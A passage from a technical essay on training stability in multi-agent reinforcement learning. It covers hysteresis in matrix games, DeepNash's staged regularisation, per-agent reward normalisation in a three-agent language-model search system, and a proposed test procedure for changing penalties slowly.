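The Stag Hunt shows hysteresis. The payoffs in the first and last columns are the same, yet the learners almost never cooperate in one case and almost always do in the other. Cooperating is the better choice here when the other player cooperates more than half the time. The learners start out cooperating 25% of the time, and the planner's temporary rewards raise that rate above half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more, so cooperation collapses once the planner is gone.

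The result for Chicken is harder to interpret. At the game's stable equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects, so joint cooperation should be close to zero. It instead averaged 53.8%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points between runs, which suggests that many runs were still changing when the experiment ended. The Prisoner's Dilemma runs hadn't fully settled either. The two players' total payoff averaged 2.60, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so exactly one player was still cooperating in roughly 29% of play. A developer who stops a reversal test too early could mistake a slow return for hysteresis.

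Baumann and colleagues also found that the planner handed out smaller rewards and punishments over time. Once defection is rare, punishing the few defectors takes less total intervention than rewarding everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total fell toward zero, although cooperation still depended on the planner's intervention. Similarly, a penalty that developers set may still be necessary even if agents hardly ever incur it.

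All results in the table use exact gradients. When the planner worked from estimates, joint cooperation with the planner present reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but still 96.0% in the Stag Hunt.

### A reference policy replaced in stages

DeepNash is a program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by having it play against itself with regularised rewards. If π is the probability of the action a player chooses and π_ref is its probability under a reference policy, the player's reward is reduced by

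0.2 · log(π/π_ref)

and the opponent's reward is increased by the same amount. The game stays zero-sum, and the penalty damps the circling. The agents settle at an equilibrium of the altered game, which then becomes the reference for the next stage.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both play heads half the time. They start from a poor reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. In the first stage, the players settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads. Solving the same conditions for the next two stages gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. Near the equilibrium, each stage cuts the remaining distance to about a fifth, so little of the regulariser's bias remains after a few stages.

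In Stratego, the first hundred or so stages lasted 10,000 updates each, and later ones lasted 100,000. The reward moved evenly from the old reference to the new one during the first half of each stage, then stayed fixed for the second half to give the agents time to settle. The reward also changes more slowly on its own as the agents approach equilibrium, because each new reference is closer to the last. Perolat and colleagues set the Adam optimiser's momentum to zero, which avoids the delay that can make the agents' strategies spiral outward when they cycle.

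DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon platform, which placed it third in the platform's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. These results show that staged regularisation can work in a very large game, but they don't measure how far DeepNash is from equilibrium. Measuring that would require training a best response to DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues consider computationally intractable in Stratego. The convergence proof covers only the idealised method, and the evidence that the network converges is indirect.

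These three experiments change a tax rule, a planner's payments and a reference policy. None slowly raises a penalty that one agent incurs when another catches it, and their main results don't compare fast and slow versions of the same change. The available evidence on language models trained together concerns instability under fixed rewards.

### Gradient spikes in a three-agent search system

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three language-model agents to answer questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If it does, an answer agent writes the reply. Otherwise, a search agent writes a query. All three receive the same reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions.

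The standard training method here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It runs the whole system several times on the same question and scores each run by

(R − μ)/σ

where R is the run's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. GRPO then applies this score to everything any agent wrote during the run.

This causes trouble when an agent takes part in some runs more than in others. In a constructed example, suppose that four of five runs succeed without a search, while the fifth fails after several searches. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every search query gets a score of −2. The average squared score for the search agent is 4, when it should be about 1. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction they found to be small, an agent's expected squared gradient is multiplied by

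(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²)/σ²

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation over the outputs of agent k only.

The remedy is to score each agent's outputs with that agent's own μ_k and σ_k. In the example, all the search queries come from the same failed run and have the same reward, so they get a score of 0 and cause no update. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions, before and after this change. The models have 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the agents either share one network or have one each.

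| System | GRPO | Scored per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion, shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion, separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the separate 3-billion-parameter system, the search agent had the largest gradient spikes, early in training and again around the middle. The answer agent had large spikes at the beginning, and the verifier had smaller ones. In the separate 7-billion-parameter system, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became undefined, a numerical failure. The system learned to avoid searching altogether. Scoring per agent kept the gradients much smoother in both systems.

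The average improvement depends heavily on the one failed system. Feng and colleagues report an overall gain of 15.2%, which matches the relative increase in the mean of the four rows, from 34.7% to 40.0%. Without the last row, the relative increase is about 5%, and gains of one or two points are small enough for variation between seeds to matter. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.1% with a single agent, so the repaired three-agent system was only slightly better.

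The agents in this system share a goal, so a conflict like the one between the worker and the monitor can't explain the spikes. Feng and colleagues removed most of the spikes without changing the rewards or who interacts with whom. The main problem was the size of the updates, since in a further test on the separate 7-billion-parameter system, using each agent's own standard deviation but the common mean was enough to raise accuracy from 28.0% to 42.9%.

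### Collapse with only one agent

Similar failures occur without any other learners. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model with 4 billion parameters on multi-step tasks, including household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. The reward rules stayed the same. Before comparing methods, the researchers stabilised the set-up by having the model imitate successful attempts, penalising badly formatted output and, where necessary, keeping the model close to its starting policy.

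One experiment compared ways of limiting how far an update can move the policy. These methods use the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Two lenient methods, SAPO and CISPO, still let outputs influence learning when this ratio is far from 1. Both learned faster than GRPO at first but collapsed around step 130. Gradients grew very large, the model moved far from its starting policy, and the share of correctly formatted output dropped, along with the success rate.

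Wang and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to outputs that had scored below average and that the policy had already become less likely to produce. Further updates kept lowering their probability. Excluding these outputs from the updates raised success on ALFWorld from 25% to 77% for SAPO and from 54% to 79% for CISPO. A stronger pull toward the starting policy raised SAPO's success only to 48% and lowered CISPO's to 38%.

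Old data also made training worse. When Wang and colleagues made more updates from each round of collected data, success on ALFWorld fell from 61% to 53%.

The tasks and methods differ from those of Feng and colleagues, so this experiment doesn't rule out that interaction contributed to the three-agent failure. But it shows that exploding gradients and a sudden loss of performance aren't enough to identify the cause. If a multi-agent run collapses after the developers raise a penalty, they need to know whether it would have collapsed without the increase, and whether a single agent trained alone would also collapse.

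### When a small penalty has a large effect

Scoring runs relative to a group creates another problem for developers who want to change a penalty slowly. In a constructed example, five runs all give the correct answer, but one of them includes an invalid action and loses λ. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. Their mean is 1 − 0.2λ and their standard deviation is 0.4λ, so the score of the penalised run is

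−0.8λ/(0.4λ) = −2.

The size of the penalty cancels out because the standard deviation shrinks along with it, so a penalty of 0.001 affects this group as strongly as a penalty of 0.1. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this only matters when λ is also tiny. In groups where some answers are right and others wrong, a small penalty changes the scores only slightly.

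Raising λ gradually from zero can therefore cause a sudden change in training, because any penalty above zero has its full effect on every group whose runs are otherwise equal. Such groups become more common as the agents get better at the task. Scoring per agent doesn't solve this, because it also divides by a standard deviation. Developers should therefore record how the penalty changes the scores, as well as the value of λ. Dividing by a fixed number instead would keep the change gradual, but might bring back some of the uneven updates that the standard deviation was meant to correct.

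### A test procedure for slow changes

The following procedure is an inference from the theory. Only one of the experiments above, the switch-off test by Baumann and colleagues, resembles any part of it. "Behaviour" here means the agents' action probabilities in a fixed set of situations.

Developers first train the system with λ fixed, separately at its starting value and its intended final value, for as long as the planned change will take. If training collapses or keeps oscillating in these runs, changing λ is not the cause. They can then freeze all the agents but one and continue training that one. If it still collapses, its own updates are probably the cause, as in *ARLArena*. If it collapses only when the others are also learning, interaction between the agents is the more likely cause.

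Experimenters next measure how long training takes to recover from a disturbance, because this recovery time limits how fast the reward parameter λ can change. They can take a run that has settled, train one agent on a slightly different reward for a few hundred updates, and then restore the original reward. They then compare this run with undisturbed copies from the same checkpoint. If the difference shrinks steadily, the behaviour is locally stable. If it shrinks while swinging back and forth, the agents are circling inward, and a larger step size could make them circle outward. If the disturbed run settles into a different behaviour, there is more than one stable behaviour at that λ.

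Recovery may slow as λ approaches a particular value. This can happen because a fold is near, or because the networks are losing their ability to learn. To distinguish these causes, the developers can train new networks to imitate the current behaviour and repeat the disturbance with them. If the new networks also recover slowly, the game is the more likely cause.

Developers should change λ at two speeds, perhaps four times as fast in one run as in the other. The fast run should first spend extra time at the starting value, so that the networks in both runs have had the same number of updates when λ reaches its final value. Otherwise, the effects of longer training could look like effects of speed. To measure the tracking error, developers also need a few runs that have settled at fixed values of λ between the starting and final values.

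| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tracking error is about four times as large in the fast run, and both runs end with the same behaviour | Ordinary lag, which a slower change reduces |
| The tracking error is about the same in both runs | Noise or another source of error that doesn't depend on the speed of λ |
| Both runs jump to a different behaviour, at nearly the same λ | A fold |
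| Only the fast run ends with a different behaviour | Rate-induced tipping |
| The slow run does worse | An instability that has more time to grow, or chance jumps during a longer stay near a boundary |

Developers can test for hysteresis by returning λ to its starting value at the same speed and then waiting for several recovery times. If the distance to equilibrium halves every 5,000 updates, 50,000 updates reduce it to about a thousandth. Agents that return to their original behaviour show no hysteresis over the tested range. If their behaviour is still changing, the test needs to run longer.

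Lag alone can make the upward and downward paths differ, so a difference between them doesn't prove hysteresis. In the regularised inspection game, violations near λ = 1 were about 0.0025 below equilibrium while the penalty was rising. If the penalty falls at the same speed, they are about 0.0025 above it, which makes the gap between the paths about 0.005. Halving the speed halves this gap. With a fold, part of the gap remains however slowly λ changes.

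If the agents settle at a new behaviour and stay there after λ is restored, the imitation test can again help explain why. If new networks that have copied the behaviour keep it as they continue learning, this suggests that the game itself has a second stable equilibrium. If they return to the original behaviour, the old networks had probably stopped learning.

The developers should repeat each experiment over random seeds that change both the networks' starting weights and the randomness in training. They should report individual runs, since an average of 50% cooperation could mean that every run is at 50%, or that half are at 0% and half at 100%. Detecting rare jumps takes many runs. If none of ten runs jumps, the true probability of a jump could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a probability of 5% or more at that level takes 59 runs without a jump.

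Testing slow reward changes on language models takes a lot of compute, though it is possible with small ones. Feng and colleagues report that training their search system with separate 3-billion-parameter models took about 13 hours on four H100 GPUs, or 52 GPU-hours. If every run took that long, comparing a fixed penalty, a fast change and a slow change would need about 1,560 GPU-hours with ten seeds per condition, and about 9,200 with 59. A first test could vary the system's penalty for invalid actions, which they set to 0.01 for search. To study oversight more directly, developers could give the verifier its own reward and slowly change its penalty for each check.
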